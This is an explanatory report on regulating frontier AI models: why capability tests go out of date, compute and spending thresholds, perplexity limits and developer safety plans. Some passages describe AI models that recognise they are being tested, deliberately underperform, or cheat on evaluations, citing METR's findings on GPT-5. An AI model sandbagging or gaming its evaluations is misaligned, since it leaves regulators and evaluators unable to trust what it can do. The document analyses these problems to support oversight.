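# Regulating AI without regulator-designed capability tests

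## Why do tests of AI models go out of date, and why might regulators stop writing them?

A capability evaluation is a test or experiment that measures what an AI model can do, such as finding vulnerabilities in software or working through a biology problem. AI developers run evaluations before they release a model, and outside organisations and some government bodies run their own. The results matter most for frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. The severe risks that worry governments (help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of human control over an AI system) depend on what a model can do.

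One way to regulate such models is with a regulator-designed test, for which a public authority sets the tasks, the method and the pass mark. A developer whose model falls on the wrong side of the mark has to hold it back or add protections. The main weakness of this approach is that tests of AI models go out of date within months. Some people therefore want governments to employ permanent staff who keep writing new tests, while others want regulators to use rules that don't require them to write tests.

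### How a fixed test stops working

An evaluation consists of tasks, a scoring rule, usually a record of how people do on the same tasks, and a harness, the software that gives the model the tasks, memory and tools. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, mostly uses software tasks and rates each by how long it takes a human expert. It then summarizes a model's performance in one number, the time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes about half the time.

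Once models solve nearly every task in a fixed set, the scores no longer separate a good model from a much better one. A regulator also can't use them to conclude that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, which is the conclusion it most wants to draw. METR was close to this point at the start of 2026. The tasks behind its original calculation mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the best model would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). That interval runs from most of a working day to more than eight working days, so the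 estimate couldn't distinguish between two very different levels of capability.

The interval is that wide because the suite has few long tasks, and METR had to guess the human completion time for many of them. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the measure, counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most when the critique was published. With 14 tasks and a true success rate of one half, the standard error of the measured success rate is about 13 percentage points, or roughly two tasks. One or two lucky successes therefore lengthen the estimated horizon a lot.

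The remedy is longer tasks, which are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Two human attempts at each task would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time, which could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

A test can also fail because a model has trained on its tasks or on similar ones. In the simplest case, the questions and answers are in the training data and the model memorises them. Test-writers guard against this by keeping the scored tasks private. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes reasoning tests for AI, explains in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) why privacy is no longer enough. A developer can have a model generate new tasks in the style of the public examples, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning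 that worked, repeating this over millions of tasks. If the private tasks resemble the public ones, the model has in effect practised them.

The Foundation believes that this happened to its first two tests, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is that when it ran Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the right colours for the numbers in the puzzles, even though the prompt contained neither the test's name nor the code that assigns a colour to each number.

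The effect of training for a test depends on what the test is for. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most tasks in the range it examined were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering, skills that OpenAI has openly trained for. A model that has practised finding software vulnerabilities is better at finding them, so a high score on that test still indicates a real risk. Training is more of a problem when the tasks stand in for something broader, such as general reasoning, because practice then raises the score more than it raises the broader ability.

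Tests can also mislead when a model can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Such a model may behave more carefully in a test than in ordinary use, or hold back a skill, so its results look like those of a harmless or less able model. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how its staff used evidence other than test scores to check whether OpenAI's GPT-5 was holding back. They used AI to review the model's written reasoning, concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading.

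### The case of ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI tests, devised by the researcher François Chollet, show how much faster tests now go out of date. The first appeared in 2019 and stayed hard until 2024. The second followed in March 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2025 public competition scored 24%, and that the winner a year later scored 91.25%.

The ARC Prize Foundation took unusual care in building ARC-AGI-3, which it released in March 2026. The test consists of small games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and has to work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so blind trial and error does badly. The Foundation set up its own game studio, tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and ran random play for up to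 a million steps to make sure that no level after the introductory one could be won by luck. It also checked for repetition, treating two games as probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. At launch, ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI.

Just over five months later, scores on the test were close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the September results, and Faisal reports the later ones.

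| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models at launch | 0.26% | no figure | ARC Prize |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| By December | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| By December | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| By December | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no figure | Faisal |

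The two columns of scores come from the same games. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize now publishes both scores because the standard score allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapted score shows how a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it.

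The designers had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from AI, but in the adapted setup GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The Foundation is already working on ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to launch in early 2027.

ARC-AGI-3 measures general reasoning in games with fixed rules and definite endings. It does not test for danger, and a test of knowledge about pathogens may not go out of date at the same speed. But METR has reported a related difficulty much closer to what regulators care about. Its November update on the skills that could speed up AI research, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

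Tests are hard to keep up to date partly because a computer cannot mark the tasks that still challenge the models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes how METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Someone with judgement has to mark the open-ended tasks. One of the new tasks was to design an AI evaluation, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. For now, then, a government that wants new tests cannot simply have a model write them.

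### Keep writing tests, or stop?

Supporters of a permanent public team can point to the ARC Prize Foundation, which has replaced its test twice and is building the next. On this view, regulators should replace outdated tests rather than stop writing them. A public team would not depend on AI companies for its income, and it could use secret knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers that no company has.

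Dean Ball, a former White House staff member who contributed to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is the clearest advocate of the opposite case. In *What Should Be Done*, written in June 2026 just after the US government had restricted the release of two frontier models, Ball predicted that a standard the administration produced the next day "may well become irrelevant by September". Ball wants licensed private auditors to do the checking, and disclosed two interests on that side, a job at OpenAI that was about to start and an affiliation with Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI.

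Ball and Fathom both start from how fast AI changes. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law, so writing perfect rules and freezing them will fail. A law's wording can also go out of date. Caputo (2025) noted in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the European Union's AI Act uses the term "models", which was reasonable when legislators drafted it, but that agents and larger systems were becoming important sources of risk. The speed of change is a good reason to keep test questions out of statutes, but a weaker reason to stop agencies from writing them, because an agency with the power to change its own tests does not have to wait for a legislature. Ball's September prediction also covers agency standards, but it rests partly on doubts about the people who would write them.

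Regulators may also stop writing tests because they lack the knowledge to write good ones. Ball argues that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that the leading developers are best placed to write a good one, and that only experience with real users will improve it. OpenAI's experience with the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark supports part of this argument. In July 2026 its staff could not understand why their GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on the benchmark's games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the scores tripled after staff changed two settings. OpenAI knew something about its own product that the outside testers had not used.

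The same episode also shows the limit of the argument. OpenAI wanted a high score on ARC-AGI-3, so it had good reason to look for the missing settings. But a developer is better off with a low score on a test of whether its model can help build a weapon. On such a test, developers have little to gain from good elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability, even though they know best how to do it.

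Developers will also train for a published test once sales depend on the score, either by the loop that the ARC Prize Foundation described or by buying practice material from contractors. Keeping the test secret helps, but a company cannot plan around a requirement it has never seen. Ball complains that under the American restrictions of 2026, developers did not know what they had to show, and that the administration did not know either. A regulator can partly solve this problem by publishing the skill it will measure and the level required, while keeping the tasks secret. That works only as long as the hidden tasks differ enough from anything public, so someone has to keep inventing new ones.

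The last argument is about staff. Ball writes that the work needs exceptional technical experts, who expect salaries far above public pay scales, large amounts of computing power at short notice, and a freedom of action that the law often denies to agencies. This is plausible, but the essay's own example fits it badly. Pay did not stop the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body for testing AI, from hiring a director with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic. By Ball's account, senior officials fired him within days.

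Together, these arguments are strong against a test that a legislature writes once and leaves in force. They are weaker against a well-funded team that rewrites its tests every few months, though few governments have tried to build such a team on the scale required. Most of the arguments also apply to private test-writers, since models reach the maximum score on a test just as quickly whoever wrote it.

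Those who would do without regulator-designed tests have three main instruments to offer:

- A compute threshold applies legal duties to any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations, a quantity that nobody needs a test to find out.
- In a process audit, outsiders look at how a developer works, and in the simplest version they check whether it did what its own written safety plan promised.
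- A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the developer has to supply it.

### Four jobs that the debate runs together

"Testing AI" covers four different jobs, and an argument about one of them often passes for an argument about all.

Somebody has to design the evaluation by choosing the tasks, the scoring and the comparison with people. Designing ARC-AGI-3 took a game studio and hundreds of human testers. The design is the part of testing that goes out of date, and the arguments about slow laws and published targets are mostly about it.

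Running an evaluation is separate work from designing its tasks. In the two columns of ARC-AGI-3 scores, GPT-6 Astra played the same games but scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the software around it. A regulator could use tasks from the best designers in the world and still get a score that is far too low.

Someone must then interpret the results, such as a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours or a low score from a model that may have underperformed on purpose. METR's staff needed to see GPT-5's reasoning and get answers from OpenAI before they would trust their own measurements of the model. Even a perfect score needs interpretation. ARC Prize, for example, stated that beating its test would not prove that a system has human-level general intelligence.

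Finally, someone must decide whether the result is good enough. Measurement alone cannot settle this, because it depends on how much risk the public should bear, what the model's benefits are worth, and who loses when the evidence is weak. The arguments about expertise and pay support letting outsiders design, run and perhaps interpret evaluations, but not letting them make this decision for the government. However, an official who cannot follow the interpretation will have trouble making it.

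## What can a compute threshold decide, and how fast does it go out of date?

A compute threshold is based on a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and California's is ten times higher, at 10^26.

Unlike a test score, a compute count doesn't depend on how the model behaves. But whoever sets the threshold is guessing how much compute it takes to make a dangerous model, and that amount changes every year.

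### Counting the operations

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes six operations per parameter per token:

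training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for large "dense" models, in which every parameter is used for every token. For example, Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10^11 parameters and by 1.56 × 10^13 tokens gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's.

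A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% use. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 23 days. A company has to reserve that much hardware well ahead, so it knows before training starts roughly where its model will fall relative to the threshold.

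The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. That margin makes no difference for Llama 3.1, but it matters for a model whose developer estimates its training compute at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, since the true figure could be just over the threshold.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, republished by the Institute for Law and AI, explains why regulators like compute as a measure. Every developer needs compute, can estimate it in advance, and can in principle prove the amount afterwards. Large training runs also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. The biggest advantage over a test is probably that a regulator can apply a compute threshold before the model exists.

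Training compute gives some indication of a model's ability because of scaling laws, the regular relationship between that compute and the model's errors in predicting text. More compute, spent on a sensible mix of parameters and data, lowers the error by a predictable amount. Practical skills improve less smoothly. The same article describes how early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly add or multiply until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, after which their scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Even so, a regulator can't tell from the compute figure whether a model can complete a dangerous task.

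### What happens when a model crosses the EU's line

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of July 27, 2026, lists benchmarks among the tools for measuring them. As a shortcut, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities unless its provider, the company that puts it on the market, shows otherwise.

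The shortcut covers only the first of five steps.

| Step | Who supplies the evidence | Is capability evidence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model is or will be over the line | Provider | No, only a compute estimate |
| Rebuttal of the presumption | Provider | Yes, actual or forecast benchmark results |
| Designation of a model below the line | Commission, or its scientific panel | Yes, alongside facts such as the number of users |
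| Duties after classification | Provider | Yes, the provider must evaluate the model |
| Moving the line | Commission | Yes, to know which models now count as most advanced |

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold, which can be before training begins. The notice gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how the provider calculated it. An official who knows something about hardware can check most of this with basic arithmetic.

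Handling a rebuttal takes much more skill. A provider whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but the provider has the burden of proof. Under the guidelines, it should send benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The Commission also strongly advises including details of the design, the data and the tools the model will use. Officials then decide whether the arguments "manifestly" cast doubt on the presumption. They don't accept safeguards as a reason, because a capable model still poses the risk that the safeguards are meant to reduce. The duties apply while the Commission decides, so a rebuttal doesn't delay them.

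A developer filing a rebuttal benefits from low scores, so it has little reason to bring out the model's full ability. Staff at the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, have to tell from the file whether the evaluation was half-hearted.

The standard for rebuttal also changes, because the Commission treats "high-impact capabilities" as a level that rises as the most advanced models improve. A model that would have counted as highly capable in 2024 might win an exemption in 2026 because others have overtaken it. That makes sense if the aim is to keep the list of regulated models short, but less so if the worry is a particular ability, such as help with a biological weapon, which is no less dangerous once better models exist.

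The European Commission can designate models below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the possible grounds. The Act relies on this power to cover capable models that need little compute, but nobody has to report such a model, so officials must first find it. The Commission put the detailed criteria for designation on a list of lower priorities for 2026, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026), an article for the regulatory news service MLex.

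A model enters the systemic-risk class as soon as it crosses the compute threshold, without any decision by the Commission. Its provider must then evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). So crossing a threshold based on a count of operations still leads to capability evaluations that officials have to understand.

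### The American line, and what compute can't settle

California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish and follow safety plans, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) notes that the order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained on biological sequence data. California did not adopt the lower threshold.

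SB 53 has no rebuttable presumption. It defines a frontier model solely by whether its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. California therefore avoids the hardest part of the Commission's work, but the state cannot designate a capable model below that threshold as a frontier model. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them.

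Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, among the best-known defenders of compute thresholds, argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is the most suitable measure available for picking out models that deserve a closer look. But they call it an imperfect proxy for risk and say regulators should not use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* takes the same view and treats the threshold as a filter for selecting models for further scrutiny.

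The Commission's own examples show why the compute filter can't also determine which safeguards a model needs. The Commission uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds that threshold but can do only one thing. A chatbot trained with the same compute could write code, answer chemistry questions and hold a conversation. No sensible regulator would require the same safeguards for both, because the choice depends on what a model can do, who can use it and what it is connected to.

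Cohere, an AI developer with a commercial interest in light regulation, made a stronger objection in 2024. It argued that models no longer need more compute to get better, and pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. The parameter counts exaggerate the difference in compute, because training compute also depends on the amount of data. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so training took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. That is still a large reduction, about fivefold, between two models released seven months apart, and a fixed threshold doesn't account for it.

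### How the line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, through better data, better model designs and better training methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, puts the fall at about threefold a year, relying on a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research in which better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. Suppose that some ability needs 10^26 FLOP today, exactly California's line:

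| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | Time to reach the EU's 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*) | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold (Barnett) | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 5-fold (hypothetical) | 2.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.4 years |

The threefold estimate is the better supported of the two for present purposes, but it is probably too low. It covers only pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Barnett leaves out reinforcement learning and other later refinements, which have produced much of the recent progress. The estimate also relies on data from before AI systems did much AI research. The hypothetical row shows what a faster rate would mean.

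The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP dates from 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer three years later needs about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023. That is not far above the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose.

Restricting compute would do little to stop new training methods from making a threshold out of date, because most of them take little compute to develop. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each took to develop. About half could have been developed even if nobody had been allowed more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A quarter needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. The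 estimates leave out failed experiments and the private work of the largest laboratories, so the true amounts were higher.

The compute used by leading developers doubles about every six months, or quadruples every year, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier is a sixteenth of the frontier two years later and covers many models that are no longer remarkable. In 2024 Cohere complained that existing models were unlikely to reach the thresholds, though this was already doubtful for the EU, where Caputo counts GPT-4 as covered. By April 2026 the complaint was the opposite, as tens of models were within months of crossing the EU's threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

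A regulator who wants to cover only the most advanced models should raise the threshold as those models use more training compute, but one who wants to cover every model with a given dangerous ability should lower it as developers need less compute to reach that ability.

Most political pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted it higher to ease the burden on their own companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly. The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the Act, and reviewing it was among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*).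 In April the Commission had still not committed to a change, and the July text of Article 51 kept 10^25.

The higher the threshold, the sooner developers can build a dangerous model without crossing it. Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, and that the compute needed for it falls threefold a year. A developer could build a model with that ability using less than 10^25 FLOP about 4.2 years later, and using less than 10^26 FLOP only 2.1 years later. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 therefore gives up about two years in which every developer with that ability would have to come forward. Losing that time would matter a lot if covered developers and governments would have used it to build defences.

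**Reinforcement learning** is a stage of training in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. In January 2025, Caputo warned that the EU's compute threshold might miss reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to this stage, unless officials stretched the Act's phrase about cumulative compute "quite far". Six months later, the Commission did so in guidelines under which a provider should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data that it then discards. If a model writes 100 answers and its developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

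That makes the simple formula misleading. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes six. If a model writes 100 answers of equal length and is trained on the best ten, the writing takes 200 units of compute and the training takes 60. Applying the formula only to the training tokens gives 60, less than a quarter of the 260 total. Outsiders who estimate compute from published parameter and token counts will therefore underestimate it for models trained with heavy reinforcement learning, which makes the developer's own records more important.

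**Compute at run time.** Neither the EU nor California counts the operations a model performs once people are using it. Yet a model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or keeps better notes, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3 in the adapted setup. Its status under a training threshold stays the same. Caputo suggests that regulators also monitor run-time compute, but a legal threshold for it is harder to set because nobody knows at release how much compute a determined user will use on one problem.

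In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, so that the small model picks up much of the large one's skill. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the large "parent" model. Suppose a 405-billion-parameter parent generates a trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. A 30-billion-parameter student then trains on those tokens and nine trillion others, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the EU's threshold, and excludes the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the parent. If the student turns out to be dangerous, the Commission has to designate it, using the criteria it postponed.

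Modifications by other companies raise a similar problem. The Commission normally treats a company that alters someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, but a company could teach the model a harmful skill with a tiny fraction of that compute. The Commission set the threshold high to avoid burdening thousands of harmless modifiers, and it admits that few modifications may currently reach it.

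Developers report all these compute counts themselves. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had not set up any independent technical way to check that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run. Billing records from cloud companies help somewhat, but they don't cover a developer that owns its chips or splits a run between suppliers. Software can tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when the customer cooperates, but nobody has tested it systematically against customers who try to hide their training. Tamper-resistant chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to spread widely.

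This weakens the claim that compute is easy to verify but doesn't refute it. A run of 10^26 FLOP leaves traces in electricity bills, chip purchases and employees' memories, and a large company risks a heavy fine if it lies. The doubtful cases are runs near the threshold and runs whose total depends on which computation is counted.

### Counting money

If training compute is too hard to measure, a law could apply to companies by size instead. Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). In their view, the risks come from everything a leading developer does, including how it uses models internally and guards its secrets, and a rule tied to one model's training run misses much of that. They suggest spending on AI research and development, which accountants already know how to check, as a possible trigger. This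 spending includes reinforcement learning, failed experiments and data, so a company can't avoid the law by moving work from one stage of training to another.

A bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines money with compute. It applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or have started to. Their duties then depend on their size over the previous 36 months, counting affiliated companies:

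- A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Only this group faces assessment by licensed private verifiers.

Because both conditions must hold, a start-up that spent $20 billion of its investors' money on frontier models and had $1 billion in revenue would count only as large. Revenue helps show whether a company can afford an audit and how many people use its products, but it is a poor sign of what its models can do. A regulator may especially want to examine a company that rushes towards a more powerful model before it has customers.

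A spending threshold also goes out of date, for much the same reason as a compute threshold. When reaching an ability takes a third of the operations, it also costs less, and cheaper chips lower the cost further. A spending threshold set to cover today's leading companies will miss a smaller company that reaches the same ability a few years later.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision, but could only raise the thresholds, not lower them. Under the bill's own criterion, the thresholds should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, and should account for advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold. At threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls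 ninefold in two years. If a dangerous ability became available at 2 × 10^25 operations, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover it.

The one-way rule gives small companies some assurance that an official won't suddenly bring them under the law. Inflation alone is a reason to raise dollar amounts from time to time, and an official can read it off a price index. But finding out whether developers below the threshold now present catastrophic risk requires evaluating their models, and the law doesn't cover those developers. A public body could supply that evidence by testing a sample of models from below the threshold, especially openly available ones. Reports of serious incidents could also supply it, though by then the harm may have happened.

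### Measuring prediction instead

OpenAI has proposed a measure that lies between compute and a capability test. On November 30, 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to require proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

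Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came, then

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Scaling laws describe the logarithm of perplexity, so perplexity directly measures what compute only helps to forecast. If a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same perplexity with a third of the operations, the model's training compute falls but its position relative to a perplexity threshold doesn't change. A perplexity threshold would therefore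 fix the main defect of a FLOP threshold, at least for pretraining.

Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Its author, Jared Kaplan, led the 2020 paper on scaling laws that the European Commission cites for its compute formula. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

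Reinforcement learning is a serious problem for a perplexity limit because it can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer close to the limit could stop improving prediction and put its effort into reinforcement learning, and the model would grow more capable while its score stayed the same. Compute thresholds had the same weakness before regulators began to count reinforcement learning, but counting more operations can't fix it here. Perplexity also misses gains from tools and longer reasoning at run time.

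Perplexity also brings back part of the test-writing problem. The score depends on the text, since legal contracts are easier to predict than poetry, and a model that has already seen a passage will score too well on it. Laboratories would need a shared set of passages that none of them had trained on, and someone would have to choose the passages, keep them secret and keep replacing them. That is far less work than building an ARC-AGI-3, because new text appears every day and a computer can do the scoring. But a developer could deliberately make a model predict a little worse.

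To set or move a perplexity limit, a regulator would need to know what models at each level can do, for example whether those below some score begin to give real help with a weapon. It could learn this from capability evaluations of many models, if the evaluators bring out each model's full ability. The results would need regular checking, because new training methods can change what a model with a given perplexity can do.

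## What does a rule that developers follow their own safety plans check?

California uses its compute threshold to decide which companies must write a safety framework, a plan for identifying, measuring and reducing severe risks from their models. Each developer, rather than the state, chooses the tests and pass marks, publishes them, and breaks the law if it doesn't do what it promised. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has a more demanding version.

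Officials enforcing such a rule mainly check whether a company did what it promised, which they can often do by reading documents. But in the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, only some of the questions could be settled that way, because the others depended on what the model could do.

### Why regulate plans?

The approach is much older than frontier AI. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. A technology standard specifies which equipment or methods the firm must use. A performance standard sets a result the firm must reach, such as a limit on emissions. Management-based regulation applies earlier, at the planning stage, and requires the firm to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them. Some of these rules also require the firm to follow the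 plan.

The US Department of Agriculture's 1996 rules for meat and poultry plants are a typical example. A company lists what could contaminate the food at each stage, finds the points where it can control those hazards, and sets a limit for each point. It also decides how to monitor the limits and what to do if it exceeds one. The department doesn't approve the plan in advance, but its inspectors can read the plan and the records. A safety framework for AI has a similar structure, with dangerous capabilities as the hazards, capability thresholds as the limits, and safeguards as the response.

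Coglianese and Lazer expect management-based regulation to have the advantage when the regulator can't cheaply measure the outcome it cares about, and when firms differ or their technology keeps changing. The first condition makes a performance standard impractical, and the second means no single technology standard suits every firm. Frontier AI fits both conditions fairly well. A regulator can't observe the probability of a catastrophe, and the tests used as a substitute go out of date. Only a few developers lead the field, but their methods change within months.

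Those conditions make the approach attractive, but it works only if firms have a reason to plan honestly and to follow through. Suppose that carrying out a plan is worth M to the firm, where M is negative if the safeguards cost more than they bring in. Let P be the expected penalty for ignoring the plan, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the sanction. A firm that cares only about money follows its plan if

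M > −P

Following the plan has to cost the firm less than the expected penalty for ignoring it. If M is positive, the regulator may only need to make the firm study the problem, because the firm will then act in its own interest. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is probably also the hardest, where neither planning nor follow-through is profitable for the firm and the regulator must enforce both. A safeguard that delays the release of a profitable model is clearly an example of this case.

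Requiring developers only to follow their own plans can discourage them from looking for problems. In one of their examples, a firm sees a 10% chance that a study of its processes will uncover a saving of $1 million, so the study is worth $100,000 to it on average. If there is also a 10% chance that the study uncovers something that helps only the public, and the regulator would then force the firm to spend $2 million on it, the expected value falls to minus $100,000 and the firm prefers not to look. An AI developer similarly has another reason for weak elicitation if a high score would trigger its own expensive safeguards.

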